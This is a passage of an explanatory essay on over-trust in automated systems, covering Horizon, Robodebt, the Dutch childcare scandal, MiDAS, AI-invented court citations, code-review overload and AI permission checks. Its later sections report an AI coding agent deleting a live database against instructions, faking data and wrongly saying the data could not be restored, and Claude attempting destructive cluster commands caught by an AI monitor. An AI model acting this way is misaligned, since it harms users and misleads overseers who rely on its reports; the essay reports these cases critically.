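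The calculation also misleads people when losses are rare and very large. Suppose one flag in 1,000 is wrong in a way that makes a claimant homeless, at a cost of £50,000. A check then prevents an average of £40 of damage (0.001 × 0.8 × £50,000), which is 20 times what it costs. But an officer who checks 500 flags has a 61% chance of finding no such case, and would then conclude from experience that checking is a waste of time.

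Checking can also do harm, which the formula leaves out. If the software is 99% accurate, officers wrongly reject 1% of correct outputs, and each wrong rejection also costs £100, then these rejections cost an average of 99 pence per check. That is more than the 80 pence of damage the officers prevent, so the office would lose money even if the checks cost nothing.

### Skills fade without practice

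The officer's 80% chance of detecting an error may not last. Bainbridge writes that people lose physical skills they don't use and can recall knowledge quickly only if they use it often. An experienced operator who spends years watching an automatic controller may therefore perform like a beginner when it fails. Such a failure is also harder to handle than ordinary work because the situation is unfamiliar.

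The operator also loses track of what is happening. Bainbridge describes operators who arrived in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. Someone who has to take over from an automatic controller in an emergency doesn't have that time. The controller may also have hidden the problem by compensating for it until it was beyond control.

Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never learn those skills. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training because their operators get the least practice.

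Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study as evidence that relying on AI can make doctors worse at diagnosis without it. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues looked at doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel for growths that may become cancer. The study was observational, so other changes at the hospitals could have contributed to the result. Wu and colleagues, whom Beck and colleagues cite, reported the same year that AI improved people's immediate performance, but that people were less motivated and more bored when they went back to working alone.

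Checking becomes less useful as officers lose the skill to spot errors. With a 10% error rate, a check that costs £2 stops being worthwhile once the officer detects fewer than 20% of errors. An officer who then stops checking gets even less practice, so an office can drift from useful checks to none without anyone making an unreasonable choice.

### When people reject good advice

People also sometimes reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than human judgement. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this tendency *algorithm aversion* in 2015. They found that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it outperformed humans. However, Shaw and Nave cite work by Logg and colleagues, who reported in 2019 that people often preferred an algorithm's judgement to a person's on structured tasks.

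*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that algorithm aversion was more common than automation bias, both among people from the US Military Academy at West Point and among members of the general public. Participants first made an identification themselves and could change it after seeing advice from an AI. They were more likely to reject correct advice that contradicted their first answer than to accept incorrect advice.

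People can reject good advice without disliking algorithms. Beck and colleagues included one correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it. Bainbridge describes a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching the process to manual, and connects this with how much skill matters to a worker's confidence and status. Bainbridge also cites an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

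Whether people accept a machine's output seems to depend partly on whether they have already formed their own answer. In Skitka's simulation, students were busy with another task and had formed no view when the aid gave an instruction. The participants in *What is Human in Judgment?* had already committed to an answer, as had the medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). Those experts gave up a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in only about 7% of assessments, with or without time pressure. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the advice was right, so it isn't comparable with Shaw and Nave's 80%.

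People's trust in a machine also depends on the mistakes they have seen it make. They may reject a good system after seeing it fail, or stop checking a bad one after a long period without a visible failure. Beck and colleagues cite other research in which people relied more on a system, and made more errors, if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. They found no such effect in their own experiment, perhaps because three examples were too few.

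The same officer could easily make both mistakes. Someone who knows a claimant's file well may dispute a correct flag, then confirm the next 50 without opening the files. *What is Human in Judgment?* measured only how people responded to advice they received, so its finding that aversion was more common doesn't cover errors of omission. An office whose staff often reject flags may still have nobody checking the claims the software didn't flag.

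## Governments and companies that trusted faulty software

An organisation that assumes its software is right can harm thousands of people, while an officer who confirms a bad flag harms one claimant at a time. The harm spreads because the organisation builds that assumption into its contracts, letters and court cases, which leaves staff little chance to disagree. This happened at the UK Post Office, in Australia's welfare department, in the Dutch tax office and at Michigan's unemployment agency. None of them used anything like a chatbot, and most of the damage came from ordinary accounting software, simple arithmetic and harsh rules.

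In all four cases, the software gave the organisation a reason to look more closely at someone, and the organisation treated that reason as proof, or close to it. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, list this among the ways that over-trust leads to bad decisions: an official uses an output meant for one kind of decision to make another.

### Horizon

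Self-employed subpostmasters run most British post offices under contract to the state-owned Post Office. From 1999, they did their accounts on Horizon, a system made by a company that became part of Fujitsu. Horizon recorded every transaction and worked out how much cash and stock the branch should have. If the subpostmaster counted less, the Post Office normally demanded that they pay the shortfall.

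Some of the shortfalls Horizon reported did not exist. In 2015, a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, was recording an £8,000 cash delivery when the screen appeared to freeze. The subpostmaster pressed the key several more times, and Horizon recorded four deliveries, so the branch seemed to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu then found that the same bug had affected dozens of other branches over five years. Another bug could prevent Horizon from properly registering a cash transfer between two counters in the same branch.

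Fujitsu's engineers were best placed to catch these errors, since they kept a log of known faults and could change branch accounts remotely. The Post Office could have asked them about the errors. According to Freeths' *Governance Lessons From The Post Office Horizon Failure* (2026), errors had appeared as early as 1996, and the Post Office put speed ahead of retesting. It later collected millions of pounds from subpostmasters without asking why the accounts didn't balance. Many subpostmasters who rang the helpline were told that nobody else was having problems.

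The number of prosecutions should have been a warning. Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office's prosecution rampage* gives an average of six convictions a year among subpostmasters and their staff before Horizon. From 1999 to 2015, courts convicted more than 700 branch managers, or over 40 a year. Either Horizon had exposed a great deal of hidden theft or it was reporting losses that didn't exist, and the Post Office assumed it was theft.

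Counts of the victims vary, partly because other prosecutors brought some of the cases. Law Gazette puts the convictions at more than 900, and the usual figure for wrongful prosecutions is about 1,000. Some people went to prison, and many more lost their savings or businesses. The public inquiry's first volume, published in July 2025, found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of the scandal, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. At least 59 had contemplated suicide.

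The victims largely uncovered the errors themselves. Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, helped organise a group of them in 2009, the year Computer Weekly first reported their stories. A group of 555 later sued, and in December 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls many times. In 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. After a television drama made the scandal famous in January 2024, Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds more.

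By 30 September 2026, the government had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants and settled 87% of the claims it had received, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. People with Horizon convictions have until 31 July 2027 to apply. The announcement also covers an investigation of the software that branches used before Horizon. One such program, Capture, already has its own compensation scheme.

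Nobody has yet faced trial for their part in the Post Office Horizon scandal. Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that detectives have interviewed 12 of the 15 suspects under caution. The police expect to have their files ready for prosecutors in late 2027 or early 2028 if they get enough investigators. The inquiry's final report was still to come in November 2026.

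### The presumption that the computer was working

The Post Office brought many of these prosecutions itself, and English law made them easier to win. Until 1999, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone using computer evidence in a criminal court to show that nobody had misused the computer, that it had been working properly at the time and that any faults had not affected its output, as Baroness Chakrabarti explained to the House of Lords in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

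The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, proposed dropping this requirement and asked prosecutors for their views in 1995. The Post Office replied that the rule was "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint", according to Computer Weekly. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, as Horizon was arriving in branches. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts have since presumed a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. This presumption comes from common law, which is made by judges' decisions rather than Acts of Parliament.

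The prosecution still had to prove theft beyond reasonable doubt, but in practice courts treated a Horizon printout as good evidence that money was missing unless the defendant could point to signs of a malfunction. The error logs and detailed transaction records that might have contained those signs belonged to Fujitsu and the Post Office. According to Computer Weekly's summary of the High Court's criticism, defendants had to explain how the computer was unreliable without having access to it, while the Post Office had no matching duty to reveal the system's faults.

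Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, tried to meet that burden. Her defence hired a computer expert and repeatedly asked for more Horizon data, but the trial went ahead without much of it. In 2010, a jury convicted Misra, who was pregnant, of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

Even if most computers work properly most of the time, the presumption can be unreliable in court, because prosecutors don't pick cases at random. Suppose Horizon showed a false shortfall in only one of every 10,000 weekly accounts. Across 12,000 branches, that would still make about 62 false shortfalls a year. If theft caused another six a year, the software would be at fault in 62 of the 68 shortfalls, or 91%. A court that correctly believed Horizon's accounts were right 99.99% of the time would still be wrong to presume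 that they were right in the cases before it. These figures are illustrative, and more theft would lower the 91%.

Changing the rule would have directly helped only a minority of the victims. About 1,000 people were prosecuted, but more than 14,000 have received compensation, so roughly nine in ten of those compensated were never charged. Most of them had paid the Post Office, or lost their branches, because it read their contracts as making them responsible for any shortfall they could not explain. The High Court rejected that reading in 2019.

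The government asked for views on the presumption in January 2025. Mayer Brown (2025) describes a proposal to separate evidence that software generates, such as an accounting balance, from evidence that a device merely records, such as a text message. In February 2026, peers tried to bring back section 69 through an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill.

Baroness Levitt, the justice minister in the Lords, accepted that the presumption could create an "enormous obstacle" for defendants, according to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Bill*. But she objected that the amendment would also cover text messages, emails, medical records and printouts from the driver licensing agency, and could bring the criminal courts to a standstill. She was more sympathetic to a narrower rule for convictions that rest solely or mainly on a computer's evidence. Earlier ministers had made much the same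 objection, and Baroness Kidron had answered them before Levitt spoke, arguing that if computer evidence is everywhere, being able to challenge it is more important.

Applying section 69 to most text messages would waste time, because the sender and recipient can usually say whether the messages are genuine. But a shortfall exists only as the result of a calculation, so the court needs some reason to believe the calculation. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, suggested that whoever relies on a system should show that it has had regular reviews and disclose the technical standards it meets. This would give the work to the side that has the records.

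Peers withdrew the February amendment. In March they discussed a change to the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts run cases. Parallel Parliament records one peer's complaint that the change would leave in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable". Kidron asked how a defendant could challenge a system without proper access to it, the problem Misra had 16 years earlier.

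*Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, in Solicitors Journal, mentions revelations in August 2025 that the courts service had covered up a software bug that made evidence disappear or seem to disappear.

### Robodebt

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits every two weeks, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. The tax office normally had only a total for the year. For decades, welfare officials had compared the tax office's figures with the income people reported to them, to find those who might have under-reported. If the figures didn't match, an officer usually investigated and could ask the employer for payslips.

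In 2015, the government began to automate this work in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The software sent people a letter asking them to explain the mismatch. If they didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that might be several years old, it divided their annual income evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the averages.

A simplified example shows the error. Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 in that fortnight. A woman earns A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and correctly receives A$500 in each of the other 13, or A$6,500 in total.

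The software sees annual earnings of A$26,000 and divides by 26, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight:

benefit due = 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50

It concludes that she received A$450 too much in each of 13 fortnights, and bills her for A$5,850. She owes nothing.

Averaging sometimes gives the right answer. Someone who was on the benefit all year and earned A$300 in half the fortnights and A$700 in the other half would have been entitled to A$7,800 in total. The software would use the average, A$500, and also get A$7,800. The method works for people whose earnings are steady, or vary only within the range where each extra dollar earned reduces the benefit by the same amount. It fails for people who move in and out of work, the people unemployment benefits are meant to help.

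The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way did not fit the law. The proposal went to Cabinet without a clear statement that the law would have to change. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled, which he denies.

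From 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. Decisions at that level were not published. An appeal would have exposed the question to a more public ruling, but the department didn't appeal, and it kept sending out debts calculated the same way. According to the royal commission, the department also gave misleading information to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating complaints.

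The scheme ended after Deanna Amato, a local government employee, took the department to the Federal Court with help from Victoria Legal Aid. The department had claimed more than A$2,700 from Amato and taken her tax refund. After it obtained her actual pay records, it reduced the debt to A$1.48. In November 2019, the government conceded that the original debt was unlawful.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), a class action, the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. Some of these people had received too much, but the government could not tell from an average who they were or how much they owed. The government refunded the money and paid A$112 million more under a settlement. In September 2025, it agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.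 The royal commission also heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves while being pursued for debts.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays working parents much of the cost of childcare in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013, the tax office used a machine-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials manually checked those with the highest scores. The score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International (2021) reported in *Xenophobic Machines* that these officials were not told why an application had scored highly.

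The model affected who was checked, but a repayment rule did more to ruin people. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of childcare costs, the tax office reclaimed the entire year's benefit. Suppose childcare cost €10,000, the benefit covered €8,000, and the parents could prove only €1,800 of their €2,000 share. They could document 98% of the cost, so a proportionate correction would be 2% of the benefit, or €160, but the tax office would demand the full €8,000.

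Fraud teams also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the agency that arranged the childcare. In 2014, they stopped payments to about 300 families who used one agency. Officials labelled many parents as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, which usually prevented them from repaying in affordable instalments.

Several people and institutions could have stopped this, and some tried. In 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of the 300 families and recommended compensation. That same year, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax office, wrote an internal memo arguing that the office had acted wrongly and should compensate them. Managers set the memo aside, and it reached Parliament only in 2020. The country's highest administrative court could have rejected the all-or-nothing rule but upheld it for years before reversing its position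 in October 2019.

Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the families, noticed how alike their cases were, and two journalists and two members of parliament then pursued the story. When parents asked for their own files, some received pages almost entirely blacked out. A parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that officials had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and criticised ministers, Parliament and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021. By 2025, the state had recognised about 40,000 parents as victims and was still working out what it owed many of them.

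### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 and cut its staff by about a third. MiDAS compared what people had claimed with what employers had reported. If it found a discrepancy, it could send out questions, decide that the person had committed fraud and start collecting the money, all without a human decision.

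One cause of the errors was much the same as in Robodebt. Employers reported wages by quarter, while people claimed benefits by week, so MiDAS spread the wages evenly over the quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost their job would seem to have earned $500 every week, including weeks when they had truthfully reported no income.

Another cause was the way MiDAS established intent. It posted multiple-choice questions to people's online accounts, such as whether they had given false information on purpose. Many of these people had stopped claiming benefits long before and no longer checked their accounts. If someone didn't answer within about ten days, MiDAS treated the silence as evidence of fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed amount, plus interest, and the agency could take it from wages and tax refunds.

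The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud decisions in 2015, after claimants and a trade union sued in federal court. It later reviewed the decisions made since October 2013. MiDAS had decided 40,195 cases without staff involvement, and 85% of those decisions were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589, of which 44% were wrong. In total, the agency had falsely accused about 44,000 people.

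Staff involvement seems to have helped, since 44% of fraud accusations were wrong with it and 85% without it, though staff may have handled different kinds of cases. But it was a poor safeguard at that error rate, and cases involving staff still produced 10,000 of the false accusations. Michigan refunded money it had wrongly taken and, after the state's Supreme Court allowed victims to seek damages, agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million in a further settlement.

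### Complaints, savings and missing records

Helpline staff who take one complaint at a time are usually right to suspect user error, because people do miscount cash and forget to report wages. The evidence against the software was the number of complaints and their similarity, which only someone who saw many of them could notice. The Post Office had that information but left subpostmasters believing that no one else was having the same problem. In the Netherlands, it took a lawyer with several clients from the same childcare agency to notice the pattern.

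The organisations also had money at stake. Robodebt's supporters had promised savings of more than A$1 billion, Michigan's income from penalties rose by tens of millions of dollars, and the Dutch fraud teams had to recover enough money to cover their own costs. Unlike a benefits officer who skips a check, these organisations gained from the claimant's loss, because each false debt that somebody paid counted as revenue or savings. Until the lawsuits came, a check that found an error cost them money twice, once for the staff time and again for the cancelled debt.

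The accused had to prove the software wrong, usually without its records. Subpostmasters couldn't see Fujitsu's logs, Australians needed old payslips from employers who might have closed, and Dutch parents often didn't know which document the tax office thought was missing. This burden also made the software look more accurate than it was. Suppose an agency sends 1,000 false debts, 200 people disprove theirs, and the other 800 pay. The agency will record an error rate of 20%, when the true rate is 100%. Guilty pleas had the same effect in the Horizon cases, because some subpostmasters admitted false accounting to avoid a charge of theft.

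### Bad policy or too much trust

Over-trust in software can do great harm without any unpredictable AI. Robodebt's formula made the same arithmetic mistake every time, so its errors were highly predictable. Anyone with the formula and the work history of one casual employee could have found the mistake in a few minutes, and people did find it. Horizon was larger and its bugs appeared only in certain circumstances, but its engineers knew about many of them. Even in the Dutch case, where the risk model was opaque, the demand for a full year's benefit followed from a rule that people had written and could read.

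Trust in software doesn't explain all four cases equally well. The harm from Robodebt would probably have continued even if every official involved had understood exactly what the software was doing, because senior officials had legal advice against averaging and went ahead anyway. The software carried out the policy it was built for. In the 2021 class action, the judge thought a blunder more likely than deliberate wrongdoing. But the royal commission later uncovered much more evidence about what officials knew, and the 2025 settlement followed a new claim based on that evidence.

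The Dutch scandal also looks mainly like a failure of policy. Parliament had demanded a crackdown on fraud, the tax office applied the rule as harshly as it could, and the courts sided with the agency. Choosing whom to check by lottery instead of with the risk model would have removed the discrimination from that choice, but the families picked would still have faced the same demands.

MiDAS is a more mixed case, because the people who designed the process chose to treat silence as fraud. But the agency could dismiss so many employees only because managers believed that the software could do the work of those employees. Staff were also involved in some of the wrong decisions, which suggests that they often believed this too.

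The early Horizon prosecutions are the clearest example of over-trust. Investigators, lawyers, judges and juries accepted the software's figures over the word of people with no criminal record. Over-trust is a weaker explanation for what happened after July 2013, when a barrister warned the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had testified for it in court had failed to disclose known bugs. The Post Office defended Horizon for another six years. By then, it was protecting its past convictions and its reputation, and the police are investigating whether its managers still believed in the software.

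The Dutch scandal may have taught officials to distrust algorithms in general. Kazim and Tomlinson describe three experiments in which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave people in the Netherlands a numerical prediction of each teacher's performance and asked them to decide which teachers' contracts to renew. Civil servants, who took part soon after the scandal became front-page news, were less likely to follow the prediction if they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. In another experiment, participants were more likely to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name. Distrust of algorithms would not have protected the parents from that kind of prejudice or from the repayment rule.

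## Over-trust in chatbots and AI agents

Horizon and Robodebt produced figures, whereas chatbots write legal arguments, reports and computer programs, and agents act on what they write without waiting for anyone to read it. A wrong figure sometimes looks odd, but a language model's false sentences read as smoothly as its true ones. Participants in Shaw and Nave's study followed most of a chatbot's wrong answers, even though they could have solved the short puzzles themselves.

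Checking a long document takes far more effort. Suppose a lawyer needs 20 hours to research and write a brief that cites 60 cases. With a chatbot, the draft takes one hour, but reading the cited cases at ten minutes each takes another ten. A lawyer who reads them saves nine hours and one who doesn't saves 19, so more than half of the apparent time savings comes from skipping the check.

### Invented court cases

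*AI Hallucination Cases*, by Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, lists court decisions about "hallucinations", meaning false content that an AI system presents as real. Most involve citations of nonexistent cases. According to Vaquill AI, a legal data company, the list had 2,184 entries on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the US. It had 1,398 entries in total in early May, so it grew by about five a day.

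People representing themselves account for 885 of the US entries and lawyers for 587. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 for 2026 by mid-October. These counts don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble or contained fabrications that no one noticed. Some of the growth may come from judges and opponents checking filings more closely.

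In June 2025, Steven Feldman, the lawyer for a company in a trademark dispute, filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist. Failla, the federal judge in New York who heard the case, wrote in *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue LLC* that Feldman had lost access to a legal database and didn't have time to visit a law library. Feldman looked for cases on Google and then put the brief through three rounds of review by AI programs, but never checked the citations himself.

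Two days after Feldman filed the brief, another defendant's lawyer emailed him a list of the errors. Feldman then filed two more documents with false citations. One cited "Himmelstein v. Comcast", but the reference led to a page of an unrelated criminal appeal. The case he meant to cite appeared in one of his earlier letters to the court.

In February 2026, Failla entered a default judgment against Feldman's client, so the client lost without a ruling on its arguments. In October, the judge awarded $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had reported the errors, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). Most penalties are much milder. Vaquill AI puts the median at $3,000 among the US lawyer entries that record a dollar amount.

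Feldman should have caught the errors by looking up and reading each case, which a federal appeals court had already said lawyers must do. Even if he had looked up only ten of his 60 citations, chosen at random, he would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one fake.

Another lawyer relied on AI to do the checking. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk found invented quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations and fined him $1,000.

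Each side in a lawsuit has a reason to look for the other's mistakes, but that protection is weaker when the mistakes are in the judge's own ruling. The most serious incidents of 2026 involved such rulings. Charlotin records a Georgia case, *Payne v. State*, in which both a prosecutor and a judge relied on invented cases. In May 2026, the state's supreme court threw out the trial court's order and suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months.

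Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a federal judge's order temporarily blocking a Mississippi law on teaching about diversity. The order, which a law clerk had drafted with an AI tool, cited a nonexistent appeal decision, quoted passages that were not in the law and attributed statements to fictitious people. The judge called the errors clerical, but in October 2026 an appeals court reassigned the case to another judge. Comparing the draft with the law and the case file before signing it would have exposed most of these errors.

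TRT Haber's *İngiltere'de yargıya yapay zeka uyarısı* reports that a Crown Prosecution Service prosecutor in England cited a precedent that does not exist. The article also quotes Lord Sales, a senior judge, who worries less about AI's mistakes than about people gradually losing the ability to recognise them, the same worry Bainbridge had about plant operators.

### A report with invented references

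In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers. The report, which was meant to be a check on automated decisions, cost about A$440,000 and appeared in July 2025. Deloitte found widespread problems, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*.

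The following month, a journalist passed on a welfare academic's concerns about a large number of errors. The journalist's first example, in correspondence released by DEWR, is a book about the welfare agency Centrelink, which the report had cited with a publisher, a year and page numbers. Those details suggest that someone consulted the book, but a language model can produce them just as easily for a book that doesn't exist.

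Deloitte admitted using generative AI and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025). It also sent the department a letter of apology (2025). DEWR (2025) mentions "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes" on its page for the corrected report. The news site Region counts more than a dozen errors removed.

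The false references suggest that neither Deloitte nor the department looked them up before publication, though either could have done so without any knowledge of the computer system. False references don't prove that the report's findings were wrong.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, the software investor and entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. He had told the agent not to change any code. It deleted the live database anyway and made up data, according to the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025).

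The agent then told Lemkin that it could not restore the database. He tried the restore function himself and recovered the data (Fortune, 2025). The OECD's entry, which is labeled "AI generated", still mentions permanent data loss, but Lemkin's post, which LatestLY reproduces, confirms that the restore worked.

When asked why it had deleted the data, the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. That answer is poor evidence of the cause, because the agent had just been wrong about whether the data was recoverable. The record of the commands it ran would be better evidence.

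Nobody could have relied on a reviewer to read the deletion command in time. A limit on the agent's permissions should have stopped it, since an agent still developing an application should not be able to delete the live database. Lemkin's instruction was only text for the agent to read and did not block any command, much as Knight Capital's $2 million account limit did not stop any trades. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible". The company began separating development databases from live ones automatically and worked on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

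### When reviewers can't keep up

When developers use such agents, their colleagues have to review the results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year, measured by the number of pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that a colleague normally reviews before the company adopts it.

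By April 2026, output per developer had roughly doubled, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

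Applying these percentages to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened to every 100 changes the company used to make:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People did more reviewing than before, but there were too many changes to review, and the number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. Reviewers do not seem to have been more lenient with AI's work. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-authored ones were about as likely to get a human review and drew about 9% more comments.

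The company's data on reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, are more reassuring. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all changes, and that share should have risen if weaker review had let through many more bad changes. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

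The revert rate doesn't show that the programs were as good as before. A revert requires someone to notice a fault, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change instead of repairing it, so an undiscovered security hole isn't counted. The measures used by He and colleagues also miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain, as they acknowledge. If reverts lag behind a growing number of changes, their share of the total falls. Developers may also have used AI for safer changes.

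Evidence from public software projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people in projects from 224 organisations reviewed a smaller share of changes with traces of AI use than of other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few very productive contributors may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made by a person working with AI closed without an explicit review. Projects approved such changes from people with little responsibility for the code faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members.

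One possible response is to require a senior engineer to sign off on every AI-assisted change. Suppose a firm has 100 developers who each make 20 changes a month, and AI assists with 90% of those changes. Ten senior engineers would each have to approve 180 changes a month, about nine every working day. At 20 minutes per change, that is three hours a day. Research cited by He and colleagues suggests that AI already concentrates maintenance work on a shrinking group of experienced reviewers, so requiring them to sign off on everything could easily produce another approval given without comment.

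It looks more workable for a few kinds of change, such as those that affect payments or customer records. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, and set targets for how thoroughly people review the rest. The company they studied moved towards automation and, late in the study, began letting some changes through with AI review and automatic approval.

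### Permission requests

Some coding agents ask the user's permission before they run a command. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they don't agree to everything. Plans depend more on taste than commands do, which may explain part of the difference. The volume of requests probably matters too. Anthropic writes that developers may face dozens or hundreds a day, and reading 200 of them for 30 seconds each would take 100 minutes.

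Anthropic had an outside company test how well people catch dangerous commands from an AI agent. The company hired 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent on a coding task, and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

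An automatic check, in which another AI model reviews each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers stopped only six of the 116 it missed, so adding a tired human reviewer to this check would have achieved very little. If the testers had caught those commands at the same rate as the others, they would have stopped about 16.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because fewer interruptions make its product more useful. The testers were not working on their own projects, so people protecting their own data might do better. The test also used obvious dangers. In an earlier, harder test, Anthropic collected 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the automatic check missed 17% of them. In most of those misses, it detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to.

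In August 2026, Anthropic announced that the automatic check would replace permission requests by default for most individual and team customers. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For many users, the realistic alternative to the automatic check was no check, since a quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission requests switched off.

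Some of these commands are very destructive. In one session at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down programs on about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and to delete jobs that were training AI models on hundreds of chips. The automatic check flagged the commands before they ran. An engineer who approved them out of habit would have had little chance to change their mind.

### AI systems that over-trust tools

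An AI model that checks another system's work can make a similar mistake to a human reviewer. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, October 2026) tested how 11 versions of language models from four companies handled misleading information from other software. The models looked for security flaws in short pieces of code. Each received notes from a conventional program that analyses code without running it. Liu and Gao replaced some of these notes with false ones.

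Some false notes were assurances that the code had a safety check when it did not, and others were alarms that a check was missing when it was there. The models could have detected either kind of error by reading the code.

False assurances did much more damage than false alarms. The share of real flaws detected by one model, deepseek-chat, was 11 percentage points lower with false assurances than with true notes about the same operations. In a follow-up test, four of seven models lost between 13 and 19 points. False alarms did not significantly reduce the accuracy of any model.

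The models' written answers suggest why. Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When an alarm was about a missing check, the model typically went to that line and found the check, but it often repeated false assurances that a check was present without verifying them. When Liu and Gao asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it was mostly able to find the errors when it looked for them.

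This resembles a person's error of omission. Not every model followed the pattern, though. The model qwen-plus disputed false assurances slightly more often than false alarms in the first test, although false assurances lowered its accuracy in a later one. Another model, kimi-k2.6, classed most code as flawed regardless of the notes.

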